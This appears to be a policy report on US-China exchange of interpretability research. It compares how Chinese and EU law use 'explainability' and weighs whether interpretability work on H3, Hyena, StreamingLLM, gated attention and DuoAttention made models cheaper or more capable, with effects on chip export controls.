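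China has since proposed limits of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, including AI models, to its export-control catalogue. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, while the ministry was still taking comments. Licensing a technology abroad is one trigger for registration. Open-weight models come with licences that foreigners can use, so a broad reading might cover releases like Qwen, though ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If Beijing adopted that reading, Western interpretability researchers would lose some of their best test models.

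### Is this cooperation?

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two forms of cooperation. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals, then work independently and in parallel. Their example is the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024. In collaboration, they work together toward a shared goal, as when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a model.

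By these definitions, a joint paper by authors at Stanford and Tsinghua is collaboration, though between the authors and not their governments. The exchange of tools and models is harder to classify. Some participants describe a common purpose. The Fudan team wants to save others from repeating its training runs, and the Qwen Team hopes for community-driven research on its models. But nobody on the other side has to agree to anything or even know about the exchange, so it falls short of coordination and is closer to mutual borrowing.

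Researchers also borrow infrastructure, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the two harder areas for cooperation between rivals. They include research software such as nnsight in this category, and worry that people can turn it to many uses and that a partner might tamper with it. They also concede that one more shared tool may add little when so much AI software already exists. For published interpretability code, this last point seems to matter more than the risks, since outsiders can inspect the code and each side can write its own. The developers of ADAG, for example, replaced nnsight with standard functions when they wanted a faster program.

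American and Chinese researchers borrow each other's work without an agreed aim. The Qwen Team wants interpretability to be a practical way to control, audit and improve its models, while Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer. These aims overlap, since Qwen-Scope also helps to detect toxic text and produce safety training data. But before a government could check a rival's promise, both sides would need to agree on which property to look for and how many errors a probe may make, and downloading each other's code does not settle either question.

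Borrowing does not give either side access to the other's frontier models. The largest model in Qwen-Scope has about 35 billion weights. A method that works on it may fail on a company's closed models, and researchers in the other country could not check.

Nobody has promised to keep sharing. If the exchange stopped tomorrow, both sides would keep the code and weights they have already copied but lose access to later releases. That loss would grow as the old models fell further behind the ones that governments worry about.

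## Does "explainability" in Chinese and EU law mean what safety researchers mean by interpretability?

In Chinese and EU law, explainability usually means that a company must give someone an account of a system, or of one of its decisions, that they can understand and use. Safety researchers who study interpretability want to find what inside a model caused its behaviour, and a layperson may have no use for the answer. The two aims overlap in places, most clearly in a Chinese framework of 2024, but a company can meet most of the legal duties without examining a model's activations. Researchers can ignore this difference when they download each other's code, but it matters when governments sign a joint text, because each will carry out the text as its own officials understand the words.

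### The texts

China's binding text is a set of rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, which Stanford University's DigiChina project translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The other Chinese text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) from TC260, a committee that drafts many of the country's technical AI standards. TC260 issued a second version in September 2025.

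The EU's AI Act also binds American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. Its Articles 13 and 86 cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on, can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security.

| Text | Recipient | Subject of the account | What would satisfy it | Position in late 2026 |
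|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese provisions, Art. 12 | Nobody named | Rules for searching, ranking and recommending | No test; the article only encourages | In force, without a penalty |
| Chinese provisions, Art. 16 | Users | Basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | A clear public notice | In force, with fines |
| Chinese provisions, Art. 17 | Users whose rights an algorithm greatly affects | The use of the algorithm | An explanation "according to the law" | In force, with fines |
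| TC260 framework, 2024 | Nobody named | Internal structure, reasoning logic, interfaces and outputs | A clear account that reflects the real process | Not binding |
| AI Act, Art. 13 | Organisations that use the system | How to read its output | Transparent design and instructions | Postponed |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A clear and meaningful explanation | Doubtful until December 2027 |
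| EU code, safety chapter | The EU's AI Office | How the developer assessed and reduced severe risks | Evaluations and documented reasons | Voluntary; the duties behind it are in force |

### One Chinese word, three English ones

The Chinese term in these texts is 可解释性, literally the quality of being explainable. DigiChina translates it as "understandability" in Article 12, while TC260's own English version of its framework uses "explainability". A 2026 paper on AI in digital finance by Zhang Runchi, Yue Zhonggang and colleagues uses the term in its Chinese title and "interpretability" in its English one. An American reader who saw the three translations separately could think they referred to different policies.

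Article 12 encourages companies to make their ranking and recommendation rules more transparent and explainable, to avoid harming users and reduce disputes. None of the three articles that set out penalties mentions it. Article 16 is stricter, and a company that refuses to correct a breach can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator ordered large platforms to publish the rationale, aims and operating mechanisms of their algorithms, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). A video platform could probably comply without looking inside its ranking model, by publishing a page explaining that it ranks videos by what a user has watched and liked in order to match the user's interests.

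Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right to ask for an explanation when an automated decision greatly affects them. The legal scholar An Jincheng (2023) finds this provision too general to answer the important questions, presumably including how much detail a person can demand. Liu Ye (2023), of Tongji University, sorts algorithmic explanations into notice to particular people, public disclosure and filing with the authorities. Officials can get the most detail. Article 24 of the 2022 provisions requires services that can sway public opinion to file their algorithm type and a self-assessment, and Article 28 requires companies to give technical and data support to official security assessments. An assessor might be able to use that power to ask for a model's activations, but the provisions don't require anyone to establish why a model behaved as it did.

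TC260's framework comes much closer to the researchers' concern. It lists explainability first among the risks that come from models themselves, because the "black-box or grey-box" reasoning of deep learning makes faults hard to correct or trace. It calls for clear explanations of a system's internal structure and reasoning logic that accurately reflect how the system reaches its results. Taken literally, this is more than anyone can do for a frontier model. The framework also calls for research on explainability from the angles of machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction. The first would include work on sparse autoencoders, but also much research unrelated to a model's internals.

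The framework does not specify who should receive the explanations. A few lines after the passage on black boxes, it lists a model's parameters, structure and functions as core information that attackers might steal. A Chinese developer could therefore follow the framework by studying its models closely without telling foreigners anything.

The 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework keeps explainability among its technical measures, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Most of its changes concern other topics. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, describes five grades of risk and guidelines for each stage of a system's life. Neither version is binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*,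 expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They think the framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. If they are right, China will write any later standard on explainability for domestic regulators, with little thought for what foreign scientists mean by the word.

### The EU's two tracks

Article 13 of the AI Act uses "interpret" differently from safety researchers. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, for example, must be able to tell what a score of 0.7 means and when not to rely on it. The supplier could meet this requirement with good instructions, perhaps adding a list of the inputs that most influenced each score. Software usually produces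 such lists by changing the inputs and observing the output, which does not require access to the model's internals.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person seriously harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Neither article has much effect yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This clearly postpones Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so a refused applicant might argue that the right already exists. The bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules defining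 the category apply, which is probably the better argument.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU already have the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions made about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

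The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 by requesting information, asking for access to a model or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The code's safety chapter asks the makers of the most powerful models to identify, assess, reduce and report severe risks throughout a model's life. It lists benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, among suitable evaluations. A developer may add probes or autoencoders, but the code does not commit it to explaining any output from the model's activations. The chapter also mentions a newer safeguard, making a model's chain of thought transparent, but this reasoning,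 which the model writes out before it answers, is itself an output and may not match the underlying computation.

EU law thus treats explanation and frontier safety separately. Its duties to explain apply to ordinary decisions about people, whatever kind of model a bank or employer uses. The models that interpretability researchers worry about fall under its duties on dangerous capabilities, which largely let developers choose their methods.

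### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and give each a risk score between 0 and 1, and automatically refuses anyone above 0.60. One applicant earns €2,400 a month, already repays €900 of other debts and lives in a poor district. She scores 0.71. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

To explain the refusal, the bank changes one item at a time and runs the model again. With monthly repayments of €600, her score falls to 0.58. The bank therefore writes that an automated system refused her, mainly because her debts were large relative to her income, and that she would have got the loan if she had been repaying €600. This is probably a good explanation under the GDPR, and Article 86 would require something similar. In China, the notice under the Personal Information Protection Law might be shorter, since the law does not specify what the notice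 must contain. She can act on the letter by paying off a debt and applying again.

A mechanistic account would start from the activations the model computed while processing an applicant's form. A researcher might find a feature that responds to names of poor districts and remove it, which lowers the applicant's score to 0.44. Removing the feature for high debt lowers it only to 0.66. The researcher would conclude that the district probably mattered more than the debt, though each feature may represent more than one thing.

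The bank's letter was accurate about what would have changed the result but left out what seems to have been the strongest cause. A regulator looking for discrimination would want the researcher's finding, but the applicant could not use it in its original form, as a numbered direction in one layer of a model. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a bank that sent her only that would probably be breaking the law.

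With a simple model, the two accounts can be the same. Many lenders use scorecards that add points for income and subtract them for missed payments, so the bank can read the cause of a refusal from the sum. An calls one level of transparency "simulatable", a term computer scientists use for a model whose whole calculation a person can work through. Laws written with such models in mind could treat explaining a decision and finding its cause as one task. For a model with billions of weights, they are separate tasks, and only explaining the decision is routine.

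### Chinese work in the researchers' sense

Both China and the West use "explainability" to mean notices to consumers as well as the study of a model's internal workings. Fudan's Llama Scope and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope are mechanistic interpretability research, and Chinese researchers have their own term for the field, 机制可解释性. Since 2021 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state funder, has also run a programme on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods that includes research into the basic principles of deep learning. One analysis separates transparency centred on the model from transparency centred on the user, which is close to the distinction between the researcher's account of the loan and the bank's. Official policy is less precise. Neither the 2022 provisions nor the 2024 framework uses the specialists' term, though the framework's passage on internal structure and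 reasoning logic comes closest.

Other Chinese research uses 可解释性 in the regulator's sense. Zhang and colleagues blame poor explainability in finance on complex algorithms, but also on hidden bias in the data and on explanations that stop being true after a model is updated. Their remedies include audits, data governance and clearer legal responsibility.

US official usage also differs from that of safety researchers. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose. The aim of mechanistic interpretability research therefore falls under NIST's definition of explainability.

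### What two delegations would be agreeing to

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents in their original languages. They found strong agreement on transparency towards users but only moderate agreement on interpretability and explainability, which they treated as one category. The Chinese documents mostly used these terms to discuss the black-box problem, and the company SenseTime wrote of an "interpretability risk", while the American documents expressed more hope that such methods could help govern AI. The comparison is dated, since the team finished it in mid-2024 and relied heavily on a Biden executive order that has since been rescinded. It still suggests that the two governments agree most readily on the kind of explanation that requires the least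 knowledge of a model's internals.

If both delegations endorsed a sentence like the heading in TC260's framework, "To advance research on AI explainability", they could keep their word by funding different work. The US government could count grants for tracing the causes of deception inside open-weight models towards this commitment, while the Chinese government could count a programme like the one Zhang and colleagues propose for lenders, or studies of how users respond to explanations. American scientists might then ask for results on frontier models, receive a compliance standard for banks, and mistake a difference of vocabulary for bad faith. Even if both governments wanted to study causes, their purposes could differ, because TC260 wants to trace faulty outputs partly to hold someone accountable, and in China an output can be at fault for political reasons.

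Practitioners have less need to define their terms because they can ask one another what they mean, as the scientists who drew up the Singapore Consensus could. Officials could avoid the confusion by naming the object of study, for example "methods for identifying which internal components of a large language model cause a given behaviour", and by using 机制可解释性 in the Chinese text. They could also name a test, such as whether removing the component changes the behaviour. But security officials on both sides would learn from such exact wording what kind of knowledge was about to cross the border, and they might object to a project they would have allowed under the vaguer term.

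## Has understanding models' internals made models more capable or cheaper to run?

Research on models' internals has made some language models cheaper to run and a few somewhat better. Most of these gains came from engineers who wanted faster or better models, and safety-motivated interpretability has so far contributed little that outsiders can trace. In talks between rival states, an official who objects to a joint interpretability project will probably cite capability spillover. Guest and Williams gave the usual example, that interpretability research seems to have helped models take in longer texts.

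### Why long texts are expensive

In a transformer, each layer runs several attention units side by side, known as attention heads. For every token a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, which gives each of them a score s, and turns the scores into shares with the softmax function:

share_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

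The shares add up to one. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its token's share.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 2,000 tokens needs about 2 million per head, and a text of 20,000 tokens needs about 200 million. Memory use also grows with each token, because the operator stores old keys and values in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-3-8B, a small model by present standards, the cache for a million tokens would take up at least 137 GB, according to *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which is more than an 80 GB graphics card can hold.

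Most of the disputed gains are savings on one of these costs. The rest are better predictions by the model, which researchers often measure by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to picking the next token from 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. For example, after "the cat sat on the mat", a second "the cat" makes "sat on the mat" more likely. Their paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that, in large models as well as small ones, these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

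That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to diagnose a rival to attention. A state-space model reads text with a memory of fixed size:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i is the memory (the "state"), y_i is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The model needs only the latest state to produce the next token, so its memory does not grow with the length of the text. But state-space models predicted language worse than transformers, and the team wanted to know why.

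Fu and colleagues tested small models on two toy tasks. In the induction-head task, a special symbol appears in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model must recall what followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs and must recall the partner of the final token, so the answer to "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2. Attention scored 100 per cent on both tasks. Two existing state-space designs scored 36 and 7 per cent on the induction-head task, where guessing gives 5, and 86 and 78 per cent on associative recall, where guessing gives 25. They concluded that these designs could not reliably remember the token that came after a given event, or compare tokens at different places in the text.

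They designed a layer, H3, to do both:

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are the query, key and value signals, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". The shift component keeps the previous token, so when 3 arrives after "a", the inner multiplication passes the 3 to the diagonal component, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication outputs the 3. H3 scored 100 and 99.8 per cent on the two tasks.

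The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters (weights) on real text.

| Model | Perplexity on OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| S4D, an older state-space model | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, an older state-space model | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 beat the older designs by at least 3 points and nearly matched the transformer. This is good evidence that the toy tasks revealed a real weakness. But with two ordinary attention layers added, one of the older designs did almost as well as H3 with the same addition, and both beat the transformer. Those two layers seem to have supplied most of what H3 was meant to add.

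The hybrid was also faster. With 1,536-token prompts, a version with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens a second, compared with 520 for a transformer of similar size. This speed comes from the fixed-size memory, which state-space models had before anyone described induction heads. The finding helped make this fast kind of model good enough to be worth using.

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues tried to replace attention entirely. Yoshua Bengio, who later served on the steering committee in Singapore, was a co-author. Hyena alternates multiplication with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all earlier tokens, and the computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. The team extended the toy tasks into "mechanistic design" benchmarks, including counting and arithmetic, and used them to choose between designs. At a fixed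 text length, models ranked the same on these tasks as on real text, so the tasks seem to have been useful guides.

Some of the measured gains were large, but they were limited to certain conditions. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 per cent and H3 scored 0.6 per cent. At 355 million parameters, Hyena nearly matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) with about 18 per cent less training computation, which the paper rounds to 20. At the smaller size tested, the reduction was almost zero. Hyena ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised form of attention on 64,000 tokens, but was slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens. None of the language models reached a billion parameters. A year and a half later, Xiao and colleagues listed Hyena among methods that often do worse than transformers on long texts, which it was designed to handle.

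It is hard to say how much of this depended on induction heads. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online essay about H3, quotes the Hyena team as saying their work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanistic understanding of transformers, among other things. But acknowledgements tend to be generous, and associative recall goes back to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Researchers who knew that paper could have found the same weakness without Anthropic's work. The architecture came from state-space theory, linear attention (a cheaper relative of ordinary attention) and fast algorithms for convolutions. H3 and Hyena probably appeared sooner because of the induction-heads paper, but similar designs would probably have appeared without it.

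### Attention sinks, StreamingLLM and gated attention

A language model can save memory by keeping only the most recent keys and values in its cache. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that the model's predictions become much worse as soon as the first few tokens drop out of the cache. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a long book rose to 5,158. When they kept the first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

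The content of the first tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60. The researchers saw that most layers gave large shares of attention to the opening tokens throughout the text. They attributed this to the softmax function, which makes the shares add up to one, so that even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention has to go somewhere. Every later token can attend to the first ones, so training makes them the place where this spare attention goes, called an "attention sink".

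A small example shows why removing the sink does so much damage. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 4, 0 and 0, which become attention shares of about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. If the operator deletes the first token, the other two each get a share of 0.5, 28 times what they had before.

The team's method, StreamingLLM, keeps the four opening tokens along with the sliding window. It needs no retraining and kept several models stable over 4 million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times faster than the other workable method, which recomputes the whole window for every new token. The model still cannot use other text that has left the window, so the method suits a chatbot that runs all day and needs only the recent conversation.

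This gain depended on the finding, because the fix follows directly from it. But the researchers, at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia, examined the model's attention because a memory-saving trick had failed, and the finding had nothing to do with safety.

Later work tried to get rid of the sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compared more than 30 ways of adding a gate to attention. The best one multiplies each head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's activation X:

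Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

W is a set of weights learned in training. If the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, so it no longer needs a token to absorb its spare attention. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent.

That model's perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding the same number of parameters as extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95. Gating also let the researchers train smaller models at speeds that made ungated ones fail, and added less than 2 per cent to the running time. The largest difference came when they extended a 1.7-billion-parameter model to handle 128,000 tokens. On a test of long-text tasks, the gated version scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7.

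Knowledge of the sink probably did little to guide the choice of design. The team picked the gate by trying many variants, and gates in neural networks date from the 1990s. A gate at a different point in the head produced more than three quarters of the perplexity gain while 30 per cent of attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the non-linear step that the gate adds between two linear ones, which lets the layer compute more kinds of function. The sink may matter more for long texts, but they say they have no rigorous explanation for the gain on those texts.

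### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, asked which parts of a model find a fact in a long document. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in unrelated text and asked a question about it. For each head h they then computed a retrieval score:

score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens the head copied. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the document when the model writes it. If the needle has ten tokens and the head copies nine, its score is 0.9. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses essentially the same measure.

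In models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and the Chinese company 01.AI, only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1. When the researchers switched off the top 50, about 5 per cent of the total, every model found the needle less than half the time. Switching off random heads did much less harm. In one test, the needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With its retrieval heads off, the model fluently recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

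This is mechanistic interpretability in the full sense. Wu and colleagues name Anthropic's work on induction heads as an important inspiration, along with CopyNet, an older network that copied words from its input. But they wanted to reduce made-up answers, improve reasoning and compress the KV cache, which are product developers' goals.

DuoAttention took up the last of these aims. It keeps a full cache for retrieval heads and gives all the others a small one, which holds only the attention sinks and recent tokens. To sort the heads, Xiao and colleagues assigned each a number α between 0 and 1 and mixed its full and restricted outputs:

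output = α × full + (1 − α) × restricted

They trained only these numbers, on documents with hidden passwords, and added a penalty that lowered α wherever restricting a head did no harm. The training took a few hours on eight graphics cards.

DuoAttention kept full caches for a quarter of the heads in Llama-2-7B and half in Llama-3-8B, and accuracy hardly changed. In Llama-2-7B, it cut memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and generated text up to 2.18 times faster. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 1.67 and 1.50. Combined with a method that stores numbers in fewer bits, it let Llama-3-8B handle 3.3 million tokens on one graphics card, though much of that gain came from the storage method.

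DuoAttention depended on the idea that only some heads need the whole text. But when Xiao and colleagues chose those heads by their attention patterns, the kind of measurement Wu and colleagues used, the results were significantly worse than with the trained α. They also had to keep full caches for far more than 5 per cent of the heads. The other half of the design came from the sinks, which the same lead researcher had found while studying why a cache of only recent tokens fails.

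### Use in models of 2025 and 2026

Gated attention has gone furthest into practical use. The Qwen Team put it into Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model of September 2025, and kept it in Qwen3.5 the following year. In both, most layers use a recurrent method that needs less compute, and a minority use gated attention.

Designs related to H3 and Hyena are in use, though neither replaced the transformer. Tri Dao, who co-led the H3 work, later developed the state-space architecture Mamba with Albert Gu. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers, much as the H3 hybrid did. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's large DNA model, uses a descendant of Hyena. Genomes are very long, so the design's advantage on long sequences matters more there than in a chatbot.

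StreamingLLM and DuoAttention are ways of running a finished model, so a description of the model would not mention them. Nvidia has built StreamingLLM into its software for serving models, which makes it easy to adopt but does not show how many operators use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architecture of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use any of these designs.

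### The dispute over whether spillover is real

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, once challenged people who worry about spillover to name a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. He thought there had been almost none, and that a merely conceivable example was not enough. Someone replied with Hyena, which is a weak example because it was never the state of the art for large-scale language models.

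Gated attention comes closer because it improved a widely used family of models, but analysis of models' internals did not decide its design. Such analysis was decisive for StreamingLLM, which solved a narrow problem. None of the three cases clearly meets all of Hendrycks's conditions.

But his conditions may be too strict for the question governments face. He proposed measuring spillover by recording general performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, alongside performance on safety tasks. DuoAttention uses much less memory at about the same accuracy, so that test would miss the saving, which could still matter to a country short of chips.

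The record of sparse autoencoders supports Hendrycks more strongly. Many safety researchers worked on them, but by 2025 Google DeepMind's own team had found that plain probes detected harmful intent better than sparse autoencoders did. A tool that does poorly at its intended task is unlikely to have made models much more capable by accident. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* makes the general argument that anyone pessimistic about what mechanistic interpretability can do for safety should be equally pessimistic about what it can do for capabilities.

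Potts answers the sceptics with a longer list of examples. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for tracing which parts of an image a network responds to, and it helped them find a state-of-the-art image classifier. That seems to meet Hendrycks's challenge, though for a much earlier kind of model. Potts also says that the study of induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3, and that sustained study of attention, including attention sinks, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Careful study of what transformers learn also produced better ways of encoding a token's position, which help models read long texts.

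Potts concedes that much of this was free-form analysis mixed with intuition and trial and error, unlike the structured methods of the interpretability field, but he still counts it as interpretability. Hendrycks was talking about research that aims at transparency, so the two mostly disagree about what the word covers. Spillover is clearly real under Potts's definition, and the best examples under the narrower one are H3 and Hyena.

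### Three kinds of work

Research on models' internals can be grouped by who did it and why. Safety researchers study models' mechanisms to make the models safer, as Anthropic's team did with induction heads. Engineers also analyse internals, usually when something breaks or costs too much. Theorists work out what an architecture can compute and how fast. The retrieval-head study doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because its methods are mechanistic but its aims are mostly practical.

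| Design | Work that mainly produced the gain | Likely result without safety-motivated research |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | Theory, guided by a test from safety-motivated research | Later, or somewhat worse |
| Hyena | Theory, guided by a wider set of such tests | Later, or somewhat worse |
| StreamingLLM | Engineers' analysis | The same |
| Gated attention | Engineers' comparison of variants | The same |
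| DuoAttention | Engineers' analysis, building on the retrieval-head study | Probably much the same |

If Anthropic had kept its induction-heads paper secret, the main effect on capabilities would probably have been to delay two small research models and perhaps their successors. Safety researchers would have lost one of the field's basic results. To keep gains like those in the table from a rival, a government would have to restrict ordinary work on efficiency, and it would be late, because American and Chinese researchers have already made such gains together and published them. The retrieval-head study had contributors from Peking University, MIT and other American universities. DuoAttention came from MIT, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nvidia, among others, and Alibaba's paper on gated attention had co-authors at Stanford and MIT.

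Another commenter on the essay about H3 doubts that any advance of this kind has lasted as models grew, though the later history of gated attention and state-space hybrids makes this doubt less certain. But he adds that because so few such advances last, each case is weak evidence, and a single lasting one could matter a great deal. A handful of past cases cannot rule out such an advance.

Another argument in the same discussion is that any general discovery about models will mostly serve capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than making models safe and more people work on it. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve a model may add little if many already exist, while a workable approach to a hard safety problem could help a lot. Neither of them offers data, and the answer probably varies with the finding. Engineers can build little on a direction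 that controls refusals, but they can use the finding that most attention heads can discard most of the text to decide where to save memory.

The essay predicts that H3 and Hyena will make little difference to the pace of AI, yet cites them as a reason to publish less. It also acknowledges that secrecy would do the field great harm, and reaches no conclusion. For work like the induction-heads paper, the traceable evidence favours openness, but it comes only from published work. Companies that use interpretability to improve their own models have little reason to disclose it, and their gains could be larger than any reported in these papers.

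## Could efficiency gains from interpretability weaken chip export controls?

Efficiency gains from interpretability could weaken chip export controls, but probably only a little. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power Chinese companies have for training and running models. Any method that gets more work out of each chip makes up for part of the shortage, so even savings that engineers consider minor can worry officials. But the savings that researchers can trace to interpretability are small compared with the general improvement in algorithms and the number of chips at stake in a single licensing decision.

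### RAND's warning

The best-known version of this worry appears in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND. Researchers pursue mechanistic interpretability largely to gather evidence that AI systems are safe. RAND warns that their discoveries have also, "in a few cases", inspired changes to the basic building blocks of models that made them more efficient. The resulting models are no safer, but they are more accessible to developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips. RAND names no cases, but H3 and Hyena fit the description best.

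RAND also raises the counterargument that China's highly skilled AI researchers will probably find most of the same technical secrets eventually, so hoarding them may only delay their discovery. Chinese engineers at Alibaba and elsewhere have already helped to make several of the known gains, which supports this view. RAND accepts that the argument is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up a great deal. Faster progress would make each month of lead more valuable, but it would also shorten the lead gained from any particular saving, because the field would produce an equal saving sooner.

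RAND also thinks that making AI more reliable could tempt China to use it in military systems while it is still unsafe. American policymakers had a similar fear about permissive action links. They were reluctant to share them with Pakistan partly because doing so might encourage it to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. Chip controls are partly meant to limit China's military AI, so such use could undercut their purpose even without any efficiency gains. RAND concludes that it is safer to talk to China about risk management and incident reporting than about technical methods.

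### What a gain is worth in chips

Suppose that attention accounts for 40 per cent of the cost of serving a model to its users, and that a finding about the model's internals lets engineers make attention 1.5 times faster. (The numbers are invented.) The rest of the work takes as long as before, so the overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/a)

where f is attention's share of the cost and a is how many times faster it becomes. This gives 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/1.5), or about 1.15. A company with 100,000 chips can now do work that used to take about 115,000. Even if attention cost nothing at all, the speed-up would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67, because the other 60 per cent of the work would remain.

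One way to judge a gain of 15 per cent is to ask how soon the field would have made it anyway. Earlier estimates suggested that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to roughly a third every year. At that rate, the gain equals ln(1.15)/ln(3) = 0.13 years of progress, or about seven weeks.

More recent work suggests a faster rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related a model's capability C to F, the computing used to train it:

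C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each generation shared a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the best algorithms at each point in time, the factor was about 9.

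Both figures are very uncertain. The first ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50, and the second from 3 to 40. The most recent Llama generation alone gives a factor of 20, an estimate that Ho and colleagues distrust but had no strong reason to leave out.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Attention is 40% of cost (15% gain) | Attention is 80% of cost (36% gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 weeks | 15 weeks |
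| 6 times | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 9 times | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |

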